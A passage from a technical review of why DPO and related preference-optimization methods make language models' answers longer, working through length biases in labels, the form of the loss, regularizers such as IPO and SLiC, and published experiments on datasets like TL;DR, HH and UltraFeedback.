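$$\text{growth in average length} \approx \frac{g}{\beta}.$$

With a beta of 0.1, the answers therefore grow by ten times the gap in the labels. For the gaps in Park's datasets, the formula gives:

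| Beta | Growth on TL;DR | Growth on HH |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 tokens | 8 tokens |
| 0.1 | 27 tokens | 39 tokens |
| 0.05 | 54 tokens | 78 tokens |

At a beta of 0.1, the average summary would be about 1.7 times as long as before, and the average HH answer 1.5 times as long. At 0.05, they would be about 2.5 and 2 times as long. These figures are rough because HH lengths are heavily skewed, with a median of 57 tokens for chosen answers, and DPO training on a finite dataset doesn't reach the exact optimum. But the formula gives about as much growth as Park and colleagues found, and it explains why smaller betas give longer answers.

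It also shows that answers can grow by much more than the length gap in the labels without any fault specific to DPO. Reinforcement learning with an accurate estimate of the judge's reward would lengthen answers just as much, because it has the same objective.

The calculation assumes, however, that each extra token is equally valuable at any length. On TL;DR with a beta of 0.1, the predicted average length is two standard deviations above the average in the data, and few labelled summaries are that long. The labels show that people slightly preferred a summary of 40 tokens to one of 35, but they give little evidence about whether people would prefer 65 tokens to 60, so the model has to extrapolate.

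### Length and the implicit reward

Park and colleagues looked for this extrapolation by plotting the implicit reward against answer length, for both the labelled answers and the trained model's own answers. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the labelled answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the model's own answers (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68). This range includes models trained with a length penalty as well as standard DPO.

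They concluded that length exploitation in DPO comes from out-of-distribution answers, as it does with a separate reward model. The result shows at least that the implicit reward can relate to length differently inside and outside the preference data. Checking a model for length bias on its labelled pairs would therefore miss the correlation that appears in its own output.

But a correlation between length and implicit reward on self-generated text can't show that training has made the model more likely to write long answers. The implicit reward is based on a log-ratio summed over tokens, and a model tends to write tokens that training has made more likely. Longer answers contain more of these tokens, so they tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training hasn't made long answers more likely.

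A small example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose there are two equally good words to choose from at every position. The reference model picks each one half the time, while the trained model picks the first one 80% of the time. The chance of stopping is the same in both models, so their answers are equally long on average. The average log-ratios are:

| Length of answer | Written by the trained model | Written by the reference model |
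|---|---|---|
| 50 words | +9.6 | −11.2 |
| 100 words | +19.3 | −22.3 |

If answer lengths varied as much as they do in the HH dataset, length would explain about 89% of the variance in the log-ratio of the trained model's own answers. Yet training has not changed how long its answers are.

The last column affects how we read Park and colleagues' other result, a nearly flat relation between log-ratio and length. When the labelled answers resemble the reference model's output, their log-ratios should fall with length. A learned preference for longer answers could cancel this fall and produce the nearly flat relation.

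A cleaner test would give both models the same unfinished answer and compare how likely each is to stop there. Stopping depends on a single end-of-answer token, and changing its probability can have drastic effects. Yamamoto and Kawahara studied a variant of DPO that reverses the preference in pairs whose two answers are both factually correct. Most of their pairs were of this kind, so training mostly lowered the probability of the answers labeled as chosen, including their end tokens. The model then repeated itself endlessly until they left the end token out of the log-ratio.

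This casts doubt on how much of the growth in length Park and colleagues' correlation explains, but not on the growth itself, which they measured directly.

### Smaller models and smaller budgets

Rafailov and colleagues extended the analysis in June 2024 to Pythia models of three sizes. Each model wrote answers to held-out prompts, and they fitted the regression

$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon,$$

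where $\gamma$ is the change in the log-ratio per token and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length doesn't explain. They fitted it separately for each model size and checkpoint and compared the values of $R^2$, the share of the variance that length explains.

Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter ones. It also explained more at smaller KL budgets, for all model sizes. Rafailov and colleagues suggest that both patterns occur because a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features of the data, such as length. Capacity can be limited by having few parameters or by having to stay close to the reference model. They also cite Im and Li, who found that direct alignment algorithms prioritize features according to how complex and how common they are.

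The idea that a small budget makes the model rely on length seems to conflict with Park's finding that answers get longer as beta falls, because a lower beta means a larger budget.

The explanation may be that $R^2$ measures the share of variance that length accounts for, not the amount. Suppose length accounts for 4 of 5 units of variance at a small budget and 10 of 25 at a large one. Its share halves, from 80% to 40%, but its effect grows. A model could first learn to write longer answers, then learn subtler features while its answers continue to lengthen. Park's HH run with a beta of 0.1 fits this pattern. Most of the growth in average length came in the first tenth of an epoch, but length kept rising steadily afterwards. On this reading, a small budget limits how long the answers become, but length makes up a larger share of what the model has learned.

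These regressions also use self-generated text, so the token-counting effect applies to them too. That effect should make length explain less of the variance at small budgets. In the two-word example, if the trained model had moved only to a 55% preference for the first word, length would explain about 15% of the variance instead of 89%. Rafailov and colleagues found that length explains more at small budgets, so the budget result is better evidence for their hypothesis than the correlation alone.

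The result on model size is less certain because, at the same beta, the 1-billion-parameter model moved much further from its reference than the larger models did, and token counting would then raise its $R^2$. The result also doesn't imply that larger models' answers grow less. In the Tülu 2 models that Hu and colleagues measured, answers grew by a slightly larger percentage in the bigger models.

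### The same growth with a separate reward model

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) had already shown in *A Long Way to Go* that answers also grow longer in the two-stage method. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgements of long answers to questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic preferences between dialogue replies.

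| Dataset | Pairs in which the chosen answer is longer | Correlation of reward with length | Average tokens before and after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 100 → 230 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 0.55 | 203 → 257 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 59 → 94 |

The labels again favor longer answers only slightly, while the learned reward depends strongly on length. The correlations are about as strong as Park's. They are also easier to interpret, because a separate reward model gives each answer a single score instead of adding up log-ratios over the tokens the policy chose. Answer length did not grow more on datasets with a stronger label bias. WebGPT had the weakest bias and the largest growth, although the Stack answers had less room to grow because they started close to the length limit.

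Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length before and after PPO to see how much of the improvement in reward came from length. In this comparison, 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. They then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. Simulated judges preferred the resulting WebGPT answers to the SFT model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO.

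Their analysis of reward-model training also supports the idea that simple features dominate. The reward models learned little from most pairs, and in most of the pairs where they were confident, the longer answer was the preferred one. Their confident errors usually came from favoring the longer answer when the shorter one was preferred.

Balancing the data so that neither chosen nor rejected answers tended to be longer had mixed results. On Stack, it removed the correlation between reward and length. After PPO, the answers were shorter than the SFT model's (148 tokens) and beat those of ordinary PPO 57% of the time. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. A reward model can therefore give longer answers higher scores even when the labels no longer favour them on average.

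### When answers don't grow longer

DPO on GPT-4's UltraFeedback labels gave Lu and colleagues two very different results in 2024. They measured average answer length on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts:

| Starting model | Tokens before DPO | Tokens after DPO | Raw win rate before and after | Length-controlled win rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu2-13B-SFT | 262 | 372 | 5.1% → 10.7% | 10.0% → 15.0% |
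| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 421 | 422 | 22.6% → 23.3% | 22.9% → 23.2% |

With the same labels, the Tülu model's answers grew by 42% and the Llama model's did not grow, so a length bias in the data isn't enough to make answers longer. Lu and colleagues suggest that Llama 3 was stable because Meta had already trained it with SFT, reinforcement learning and DPO. The Tülu model had only been through SFT. Earlier preference training may already have lengthened the Llama model's answers, which were 60% longer than the Tülu model's at the start.

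Alternatively, this DPO run may have changed the Llama model very little. Its win rates rose by less than a point, although its average score on five other benchmarks rose from 61.1 to 62.8. The comparison includes only one model of each kind, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

Llama 3 also seems to be about as sensitive to length as Llama 2. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared Llama3-8B-Instruct with Llama2-13B-Chat. It measured how much the gap in log-probability between chosen and rejected answers changed when both were counted only up to the length of the shorter one. When the chosen answer was longer, the change was 18.4 for Llama 3 and 19.7 for Llama 2. When the rejected answer was longer, the changes were 13.7 and 14.0. Llama 3 was slightly less affected, but the differences are far too small to explain why one model's answers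 grew by 42% and the other's not at all.

DPO can also improve a model while making its answers shorter. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* (2026) measured this on ArenaHard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of an early GPT-4. When training started from an SFT model, DPO raised the win rate from 9.9% to 38.5% and reduced the average answer from 1,254 to 921 tokens. When it started from an instruction-tuned model, DPO raised the win rate from 37.6% to 54.0% and reduced the average from 580 to 533 tokens. The SFT model's long answers may have contained a lot of unnecessary text that DPO could remove, so the starting length could matter as much as the labels.

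The labels still affect answer length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* compares two DPO runs that used the same answers but different labels. GPT-4o chose the better answer in one run, while the other always counted the larger model's answer as better. The model trained on GPT-4o's choices wrote about 200 characters more per answer on the AlpacaEval 2 prompts. Since the training answers were the same, the difference must come from which ones the labels favoured.

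Using model size as the label doesn't guarantee a small length gap, however. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured the gaps for several pairs of models:

| Chosen answers from | Rejected answers from | Chosen answer longer | Median gap, characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | Qwen3 0.6B | 81% | 524 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 0.6B | 82% | 510 |
| Gemma 2 27B | Gemma 2 9B | 87% | 723 |
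| OLMo 2 7B | OLMo 2 1B | 48% | 0 |
| OLMo 2 32B | OLMo 2 1B | 44% | −8 |

The length bias is larger with the Qwen and Gemma models, where always picking the longer answer would match the label more than 80% of the time, compared with 56% to 63% in Singhal's datasets. With the OLMo 2 models, that rule would do slightly worse than chance. Many of the Olmo 3 pairs came from the two Qwen models in the first row. Ettinger and colleagues adapted their preference pipeline to favor concise responses for the versions of Olmo 3 that answer directly.

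Answer length after training also depends on the method, not only the labels. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with several methods, using GPT-4o to label the answers. After three epochs, answers averaged 2,173 characters with offline DPO and 2,076 with online DPO, so generating new answers during training made little difference. Answers were much longer with Direct Nash Optimization, an iterative method that also contrasts better and worse answers. Their average length rose from 3,281 to 3,786 characters over the iterations.

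That average overstates the length of a typical answer. The median in the last iteration was 2,796 characters, and the average was higher because about 5% of answers ran to or near the generation limit of 4,096 tokens. Park's and Lu's figures are also averages, and a doubled average could mean that every answer became twice as long, or that most grew modestly and a few ran to the limit.

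## Whether the DPO loss itself favours long answers

The length gap between preferred and rejected answers can explain much of the growth in answer length under DPO, but several papers argue that the loss adds to the problem. If they are right, DPO would lengthen answers even if judges ignored length. Their arguments start from the facts that the loss sums log-ratios over tokens and that long answers have very low probabilities.

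### Do longer chosen answers get larger margins?

In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu and colleagues argue that DPO favours long answers because its implicit reward is a sum with one term per token. A long answer has more terms with which to build up a high reward, whereas a separate reward model gives each answer one score regardless of length. They argue that DPO overestimates the chosen answer's advantage when it is the longer of the two, so the pair contributes more to the gradient, and underestimates it when it is the shorter, so the model learns less from the pair. The model would then learn mainly from long, plausible answers and neglect short, sound ones.

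Whether this happens depends on how training shifts the individual tokens. Suppose beta is 0.1, every token in the chosen answer has the same log-ratio, and so does every token in the rejected answer:

| Log-ratio per token, chosen and rejected | Margin, chosen 300 tokens and rejected 100 | Margin, chosen 100 tokens and rejected 300 |
|---|---|---|
| +0.03 and −0.01 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| +0.02 and −0.02 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
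| −0.01 and −0.03 | 0 | 0.8 |

The top row shows the effect that Lu and colleagues describe. In the middle row, length makes no difference. In the bottom row, where both answers have become less likely, the short chosen answer has the larger margin.

If the log-ratios per token are $a$ for the chosen answer and $b$ for the rejected one, and the two lengths are $L$ and $S$, making the chosen answer the longer one changes the margin by

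$$\beta\,(a+b)(L-S).$$

The margin is therefore larger for long chosen answers only if $a+b$ is positive, meaning the chosen tokens gain more than the rejected tokens lose. DPO often lowers the probability of both answers, as *Gradient-Gated DPO* showed. In such runs, summing over tokens gives long chosen answers a smaller margin than short ones.

Assuming a constant shift also exaggerates the effect of length. In *Earlier Tokens Contribute More*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) compared three instruction-tuned models with their DPO versions. The KL divergence was largest at the first tokens and gradually shrank over the answer. If each token's log-ratio is 1% smaller than the one before it, the total for a 300-token answer is only 1.5 times that for a 100-token answer, whereas a constant shift would make it three times as large.

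Measured margins don't show the predicted pattern either. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that DPO's margins on test pairs stayed close to 0.1 regardless of the difference in length. These margins are small, so a model that has moved further from its reference could behave differently.

If a long chosen answer does get a larger margin $m$, the pair counts for less in training, because the gradient weight $\sigma(-m)$ falls from 0.50 at a margin of 0 to 0.31 at a margin of 0.8. A pair with an overestimated margin would therefore get too little weight.

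Giving each answer a single score does not prevent verbosity either. Singhal and colleagues used PPO with separate reward models, and their WebGPT answers still more than doubled in length.

### What does grow with length

The number of token gradients in each DPO update increases with answer length, so a 300-token answer contributes three times as many as a 100-token one. *C2PO* (2025), which proposes a different loss to reduce bias, notes that DPO's updates scale with the number of tokens and suggests that this can lead a model to treat verbosity as a sign of quality.

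But the rejected answer's tokens also contribute to the gradient. If all token gradients are equally large and point in unrelated directions, a small step of plain gradient descent widens the margin in proportion to $|y_w| + |y_l|$. The margin then grows as fast for a pair with 300 chosen and 100 rejected tokens as for a pair with the lengths reversed, and ten times as fast as for a pair with 30 and 10. Long pairs therefore have more influence than short ones, but this alone doesn't make the model prefer long answers.

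To see when the model would learn such a preference, consider a model that makes only one kind of decision. After each token it stops with probability $p$, which is the same everywhere. An answer of $|y|$ tokens then contains $|y|-1$ decisions to continue and one to stop. The gradient of its log-probability with respect to the stop token's logit is $1 - p|y|$, so for the pair it is

$$(1-p|y_w|) - (1-p|y_l|) = -p\,(|y_w| - |y_l|).$$

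With $p$ at 1%, a chosen answer of 300 tokens and a rejected one of 100 give −2, which makes stopping less likely. A pair with the lengths swapped gives +2, so the two pairs cancel if weighted equally. The loss pushes the model towards longer answers only if the chosen answers are longer on average.

The gradient weights limit how far this goes. Suppose the two answers in every pair differ by the same number of tokens, and the longer one is chosen in 60% of pairs. As the model comes to prefer length, pairs with a longer chosen answer lose weight and the others gain it. The gradients from the two groups cancel when their weights reach 0.4 and 0.6 respectively, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.4 × 0.6. The implicit rewards then give the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred, matching the labels. The model's answers can still become much longer, because a small beta turns a small difference in reward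 into a large change in probability.

Two later papers make the same conditional claim. According to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a theoretical survey, the gradient encourages verbosity if chosen answers are systematically longer. Shao and colleagues attribute longer output to datasets in which most chosen answers are longer than the rejected ones.

The one-decision model shows that summing over tokens doesn't by itself create a preference for length. But it is much simpler than a real model, whose chance of stopping depends on what it has already written, and large updates may not cancel as neatly as small ones.

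### Do long answers dominate because they are improbable?

Liu, Bai and colleagues offer a different argument in *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to the probability of each answer:

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_w)} = -\frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_w)}, \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\pi_\theta(y_l)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y_l)}.$$

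The derivative of the loss with respect to each answer's probability is inversely proportional to that probability, which shrinks with every added token, so the longer answer nearly always has the larger derivative. The paper concludes that training mainly makes the chosen answer more likely when it is the longer one, but mainly suppresses the rejected answer when that is longer, which doesn't necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely. Over many pairs, this asymmetry would favour long answers even if the labels favoured long and short ones equally often.

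The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion doesn't follow from them. Training changes the model's parameters, and a change in the parameters affects an answer's probability in proportion to that probability:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\pi_\theta(y) = \pi_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y).$$

When the chain rule multiplies this by the derivative above, the factor $\pi_\theta(y)$ cancels. The derivative of the loss is then $-\beta\sigma(-m)$ with respect to the chosen answer's log-probability and $+\beta\sigma(-m)$ with respect to the rejected answer's, which are equal and opposite whatever the answers' lengths.

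The uncancelled derivatives are very misleading. If each token has a probability of 0.5, the derivative for a 300-token answer is about $10^{60}$ times as large as the one for a 100-token answer. If that ratio governed training, the shorter answer would have no detectable effect.

DPO compares log-ratios between the trained model and a reference model. The reference model also gives long answers low probabilities, and every log-ratio is zero at the start of training, so low probability alone does not make the loss favour short answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) overlooks this when it warns that the loss can favour shorter responses if the chosen answer is much longer, because longer answers have lower log-probabilities. The warning does apply to a loss that sums log-probabilities without a reference model.

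The missing reference term also affects one of Liu and colleagues' measurements. They plotted the log-probability of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one during training, and found that it fell below zero when the chosen answer was longer. They treat this as reflecting the implicit reward. But an untrained model would show much the same pattern, because the log-probability of a longer answer sums more negative terms.

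Later papers repeat the argument in various forms. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* states that the loss has a larger derivative with respect to the log-probability of the rejected answer than of the chosen one whenever the chosen answer is more probable. This is true of derivatives with respect to probability, but the derivatives with respect to log-probability are always equal in size.

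*AdaDPO* (2026) adds coefficients to DPO to equalize the two probability gradients. Across 16 combinations of settings, it improved the length-controlled win rate in 81% of cases, and larger gains relative to the raw win rate went with shorter answers. The paper takes this as direct evidence that the imbalance causes length exploitation. The experiment does show that changing the coefficients can shorten answers. But making the gradients equal for two unequal probabilities makes them unequal for the log-probabilities. In the exact version of the method, a longer and therefore less probable chosen answer gets a smaller coefficient than the rejected one. That could weaken a length bias that came entirely from the labels. (The practical version balances the gradients per token and within limits, which should reduce this effect.)

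An ablation by Liu, Bai and colleagues tests their explanation more directly. Their method, LD-DPO, gives less weight to the part of the longer answer that extends beyond the length of the shorter one. They applied this discount to chosen answers only, to rejected answers only, and to both, in training Llama3-8B-Instruct:

| Discounted answers | Average tokens on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|
| None (DPO) | 393 |
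| Chosen only | 352 |
| Rejected only | 351 |
| Both | 308 |

Discounting the rejected answers reduced verbosity as much as discounting the chosen ones. If the pull towards long chosen answers were the main cause of verbosity, discounting the chosen answers should have helped more. The one-decision model can't explain this result either, because it predicts that discounting long rejected answers would lengthen the output.

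The end-of-answer token may partly explain the result. When the rejected answer is longer, its end token is in the discounted part, so training discourages the model less from stopping there. This explanation is a guess, and the result comes from one model, but it suggests that the loss's effect on particular tokens can matter as much as the number of tokens it counts.

### Training on pairs split by length

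Lu and colleagues also tested the effect of length by training the same 13-billion-parameter Tülu 2 SFT model separately on two subsets of UltraFeedback, each with 27,000 pairs. The chosen answer was always longer in one subset and always shorter in the other. They trained for three epochs with a beta of 0.1 and measured the model's accuracy on five benchmarks. They then repeated the training with their own method, SamPO, which counts the same number of randomly sampled tokens from each answer.

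| Training | GSM8K | IFEval | TruthfulQA | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 40.56 | 37.17 | 33.78 | 49.69 |
| DPO, chosen always longer | 41.24 | 37.89 | 38.68 | 50.99 |
| DPO, chosen always shorter | 34.50 | 6.00 | 30.48 | 40.59 |
| SamPO, chosen always longer | 42.61 | 38.01 | 36.11 | 50.75 |
| SamPO, chosen always shorter | 41.70 | 33.93 | 36.35 | 49.73 |

GSM8K tests school mathematics, IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, and TruthfulQA tests whether it recognizes true statements. The other two benchmarks cover everyday physical knowledge and exam questions.

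Training with DPO on pairs whose chosen answer was shorter than the rejected one made the model much worse than before training. Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO underestimates the reward in such pairs and so fails to learn from their content.

The two DPO runs can't establish this, because the subsets differ in more than which answer is longer. They contain different prompts and answers, and GPT-4 may have preferred a shorter answer for reasons that don't apply elsewhere, such as a serious mistake in the longer one. Also, the preferred answer in one subset is always the shorter one, so a model trained to fit those labels could learn to be brief whatever loss was used.

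Learned brevity could explain part of the collapse. IFEval accounts for about two thirds of the drop in the average, and some of its instructions require long answers, such as writing more than 400 words. But many of its instructions concern format, which a short answer can follow, so a score of 6% suggests a broader breakdown. Accuracy on the two-option physical-knowledge questions also fell, from 81.39% to 77.09%.

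Lu and colleagues also tracked the margin on a common test set. It was low after training on the second subset, which they interpreted as a sign of underestimated rewards. It could equally mean that the model had learned from its labels to prefer shorter answers, since such a model should have low margins on a test set where the chosen answer is usually longer.

The comparison between DPO and SamPO on the same subset is more informative, since the pairs and labels stay the same. Counting equal numbers of tokens from both answers prevented nearly all of the damage, so the form of the loss clearly matters. This is possibly because, when every rejected answer is longer, DPO lowers the probability of more tokens than it raises, which may disrupt the model's general abilities. However, SamPO did little more than prevent the damage here, since its average of 49.73 is almost the same as the SFT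 model's.

On the subset with longer chosen answers, SamPO's average benchmark score was slightly lower than DPO's. If overestimated rewards were harming the model there, SamPO should have scored higher, because it removes them. The comparison also doesn't show that the loss made answers longer, since it uses benchmark scores rather than answer lengths.

To test whether the loss itself favours long answers, one could pair each example in which the longer answer wins with a similar one in which the shorter answer wins by the same number of tokens. If DPO still lengthened the model's answers, the labels couldn't be the cause.

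### Early tokens and pairs of equal length

The token sum may also give too little weight to the start of an answer, a problem that has little to do with favouring long answers. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. A model is least certain about its first tokens, and a poor start can spoil the rest. But DPO counts every token equally, so the first 30 tokens supply 30% of the terms in a 100-token answer and only 10% in a 300-token one.

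To find where in an answer differences in quality arise, they took 1,000 UltraFeedback pairs and cut both answers off at various points. Two language models completed each fragment several times, and a reward model scored the results. Completions of the chosen answers scored higher even when the cut came early. The gap widened as the fragments grew, but by less and less. Later tokens therefore add little information about which answer is better, although they make up most of the sum.

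One remedy, POET, cuts the longer answer in each pair to the length of the shorter one. Comparing these equal-length answers provably leads to the same optimal policy as comparing whole answers, provided that the comparison includes the expected value of what comes after the cut. Nobody can compute that value exactly, so POET leaves it out and reuses the original labels. In checks on three datasets, the ranking stayed the same after the cut in 91% to 98% of cases.

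Equal-length pairs are also a test of whether unequal token counts make answers longer. Compared with the starting model, average answer length on AlpacaEval 2 changed as follows:

| Starting model | DPO | DPO on equal-length pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | +69% | +50% |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | +68% | +44% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | +3% | −16% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | +30% | +13% |

Answers were shorter in all four cases, so the extra tokens contribute to verbosity. But most of the growth remained for the two SFT models. With SimPO, which averages log-probabilities over tokens instead of summing them, equal-length pairs made these two models' answers longer.

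Shortening the training answers without equalizing their lengths helps less. When Xiao and colleagues cut both answers in each pair to the same percentage of their original lengths, which keeps them unequal, the Mistral model's length-controlled win rate was between 14.1% and 17.2%, compared with 12.9% for ordinary DPO. When they equalized the lengths first, it was between 23.5% and 26.7%. The mismatch in length therefore seems to harm quality, whether or not it also makes the model more verbose.

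These experiments still don't separate the effect of the loss from that of the labels, because cutting a pair to equal length leaves some information about length. The shorter answer is complete, while the longer one is cut off partway through. If the shorter answer is the rejected one and keeps its end token, training makes stopping less likely, which could be one reason answers kept getting longer.

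### Longer on one test, shorter on another

Liu, Bai and colleagues found that DPO lengthened a Qwen2-7B-Instruct model's answers from 373 to 437 tokens on AlpacaEval 2 but shortened them from 359 to 321 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions. If the loss had a fixed preference for long answers, DPO should tend to lengthen a model's answers whatever the prompts.

The answers on MT-Bench shrank even though the training data, UltraFeedback, favours longer answers. *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention* describes a version of the dataset in which the chosen answers average 269 tokens and the rejected ones 235.

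This result is hard to reconcile with a fixed preference for length in the loss, though it comes from only one model. It better supports the claim that DPO is sensitive to length differences within its pairs. Because the loss counts every extra token, a length gap between preferred and rejected answers can strongly affect the output. Counting the tokens differently can weaken that effect without changing the labels, so changing the loss is a reasonable way to intervene even if the bias begins with the judges.

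## What IPO, SLiC and other regularizers change

DPO, IPO and SLiC differ only in the function that turns the margin into a loss. Other methods change how the implicit reward depends on the log-ratio, how much each pair counts, or which model serves as the reference.

### The three losses compared

For a margin $m$, Rafailov and colleagues write the losses as

$$\text{DPO: } -\log\sigma(m), \qquad \text{IPO: } (m-1)^2, \qquad \text{SLiC: } \max(0,\,1-m).$$

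The table shows the negative derivative of each loss with respect to the gap between the two log-ratios, with beta set to 0.1. Larger positive values mean a stronger push to widen the gap, and negative values mean that training narrows it.

| Gap | Margin | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.027 | 0 | 0.1 just below, 0 just above |
| 50 | 5 | 0.0007 | −0.8 | 0 |

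DPO's push is about 75 times weaker at a gap of 50 than at the start, but it never reaches zero. SLiC stops pushing once the margin reaches 1. IPO pulls the gap back if it grows past that point, and pulls harder the further it has gone. (The columns are best read downwards, since common optimizers largely cancel out a constant factor in the gradient.)

A margin of 1 corresponds to a gap of 10 when beta is 0.1 but a gap of 100 when beta is 0.01, so IPO and SLiC allow a lot of movement when beta is small. Papers also scale beta differently. *Improving Attributed Text Generation of Large Language Models via Preference Learning* (2024) gives IPO's target gap as $1/(2\beta)$, which is 5 when beta is 0.1, so a beta of 0.1 there is equivalent to 0.2 in Rafailov's version.

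### When the labels leave no doubt

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues made the case for IPO in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (2023). They argued that DPO's KL penalty stops working when the judge always prefers the same answer.

Under the Bradley-Terry model, if judges prefer the first of two answers 80% of the time, its reward is higher by log(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. DPO's optimal gap is this difference divided by beta, which is about 14 for a beta of 0.1 and 2.8 for a beta of 0.5. If judges always prefer the first answer, the difference in reward and the optimal gap are both infinite for any beta, so the optimal policy never writes the second.

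Preference datasets usually contain one label per pair, so every preference looks certain, even where a second judge would have disagreed. In the two-stage method, the reward model gives finite scores, which the KL penalty can outweigh. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) reports Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues' view that training without a reward model loses an important source of regularization.

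IPO replaces the reward with the probability of winning. Its objective is to maximize the chance that the policy's answer beats an answer from some fixed policy $\mu$, minus the usual KL penalty. The optimum is

$$\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,\exp\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mu}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]\right).$$

A probability can't exceed 1, so the log-ratios of any two answers differ by at most $1/\beta$ at this optimum. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) reports that a synthetic experiment supported the argument, with DPO prone to overfitting in a simple choice problem and IPO able to avoid it.

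The argument is weaker for language models in practice. DPO would need endless training to reach an infinite gap, and in the Pythia runs beta clearly affected the final KL divergence under all three losses. A language model also shares its parameters across pairs. If it can't tell 100 similar pairs apart, and the labels favour one kind of answer in 60 of them, the effect is like that of a single pair with a 60% preference. Minimizing the average loss for such mixed labels gives these optimal gaps at a beta of 0.1:

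| Share of labels for the first answer | DPO | IPO | SLiC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.4 | 0.2 | 10 |
| 60% | 4.1 | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 13.9 | 6 | 10 |
| 100% | infinite | 10 | 10 or more |

SLiC's loss is linear for margins between −1 and 1, so even a tiny majority in the labels pushes the margin to 1. In principle, SLiC could therefore amplify a slight length bias more than DPO does. When the labels are nearly even, IPO's gap is about half of DPO's. The earlier calculation estimated that DPO at a beta of 0.1 would lengthen TL;DR summaries by about 27 tokens, and it gives about 14 for IPO. Halving IPO's beta would raise its figure to about 27.

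Like DPO, IPO controls only the gap between labelled answers, so it could also drift to unlabelled paths in the tree experiment. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) similarly argues that neither DPO nor IPO handles the KL penalty properly, because the preference data and the reference model don't cover the same answers.

### Does IPO write better answers or just move less?

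In the Pythia experiments on summarization, DPO and SLiC performed similarly. IPO ended with a lower KL divergence at the same beta, and its win rate declined less, with little or no decline for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Rafailov and colleagues connect these differences to the argument about DPO's weak KL constraint.

But part of IPO's advantage may come from the scale of beta. If IPO aims for about half of DPO's gap on most pairs, it should move less from the reference model at the same beta, and DPO with a larger beta might do just as well. IPO would have a stronger advantage if its answers won more often at the same KL. Rafailov and colleagues plotted win rates against KL but don't report this advantage, only that IPO had a lower KL and a smaller decline. Their results support using IPO as protection against a beta that is too small, but are much weaker evidence that IPO's best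 model is better than DPO's.

The similarity between DPO and SLiC is surprising given how much their optimal gaps differ. This may be because the runs made only one pass through the data. If most margins stayed below 1, both losses were still pushing the gap wider when training ended.

### The original SLiC and answer length

The SLiC loss in the Pythia experiments differs from the original one. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, used

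$$\max\big(0,\ \delta - \log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) + \log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(y_{\mathrm{target}}\mid x).$$

This loss has no reference model. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, keeps the model close to its starting point by continuing to train it on a good target answer. Zhao and colleagues set $\delta$ to 1, so the first term falls to zero once the chosen answer is 2.7 times as likely as the rejected one. In Rafailov's version with a $\beta$ of 0.1, that ratio must grow by a factor of about 22,000 relative to the reference model before the term falls to zero.

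Zhao and colleagues also measured length. They trained a 770-million-parameter T5 model on TL;DR, either directly on the human preference pairs or on pairs of the model's own summaries that a separate ranking or reward model had labelled. A ranking model also graded the results against the dataset's summaries:

| Training | Average words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 23.6 | 45.0% |
| Further SFT on the chosen summaries | 31.2 | 51.7% |
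| SLiC on the human preference pairs | 41.0 | 82.9% |
| SLiC on the model's own summaries | 37.5–38.6 | 82.4–86.2% |

After SLiC training on the human pairs, summaries averaged 41 words at the checkpoint with the best win rate, 74% longer than before. Imitating the chosen summaries accounts for less than half of this growth. Length kept rising during training, even as the loss fell as expected. Training on the model's own summaries converged reliably. Zhao and colleagues suspect that length didn't settle with the human pairs because other models had written the summaries in them.

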